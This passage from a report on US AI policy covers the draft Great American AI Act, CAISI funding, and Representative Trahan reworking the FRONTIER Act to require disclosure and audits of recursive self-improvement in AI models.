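Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed a larger role for CAISI in their draft Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors, who would report to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They later split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill giving CAISI $100 million a year before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced.

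Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was already reworking the FRONTIER Act, a separate safety bill she wrote with Obernolte, to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Such audits could reveal the made-up case even if the developer never planned to release its model. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and a bill that passed both chambers would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
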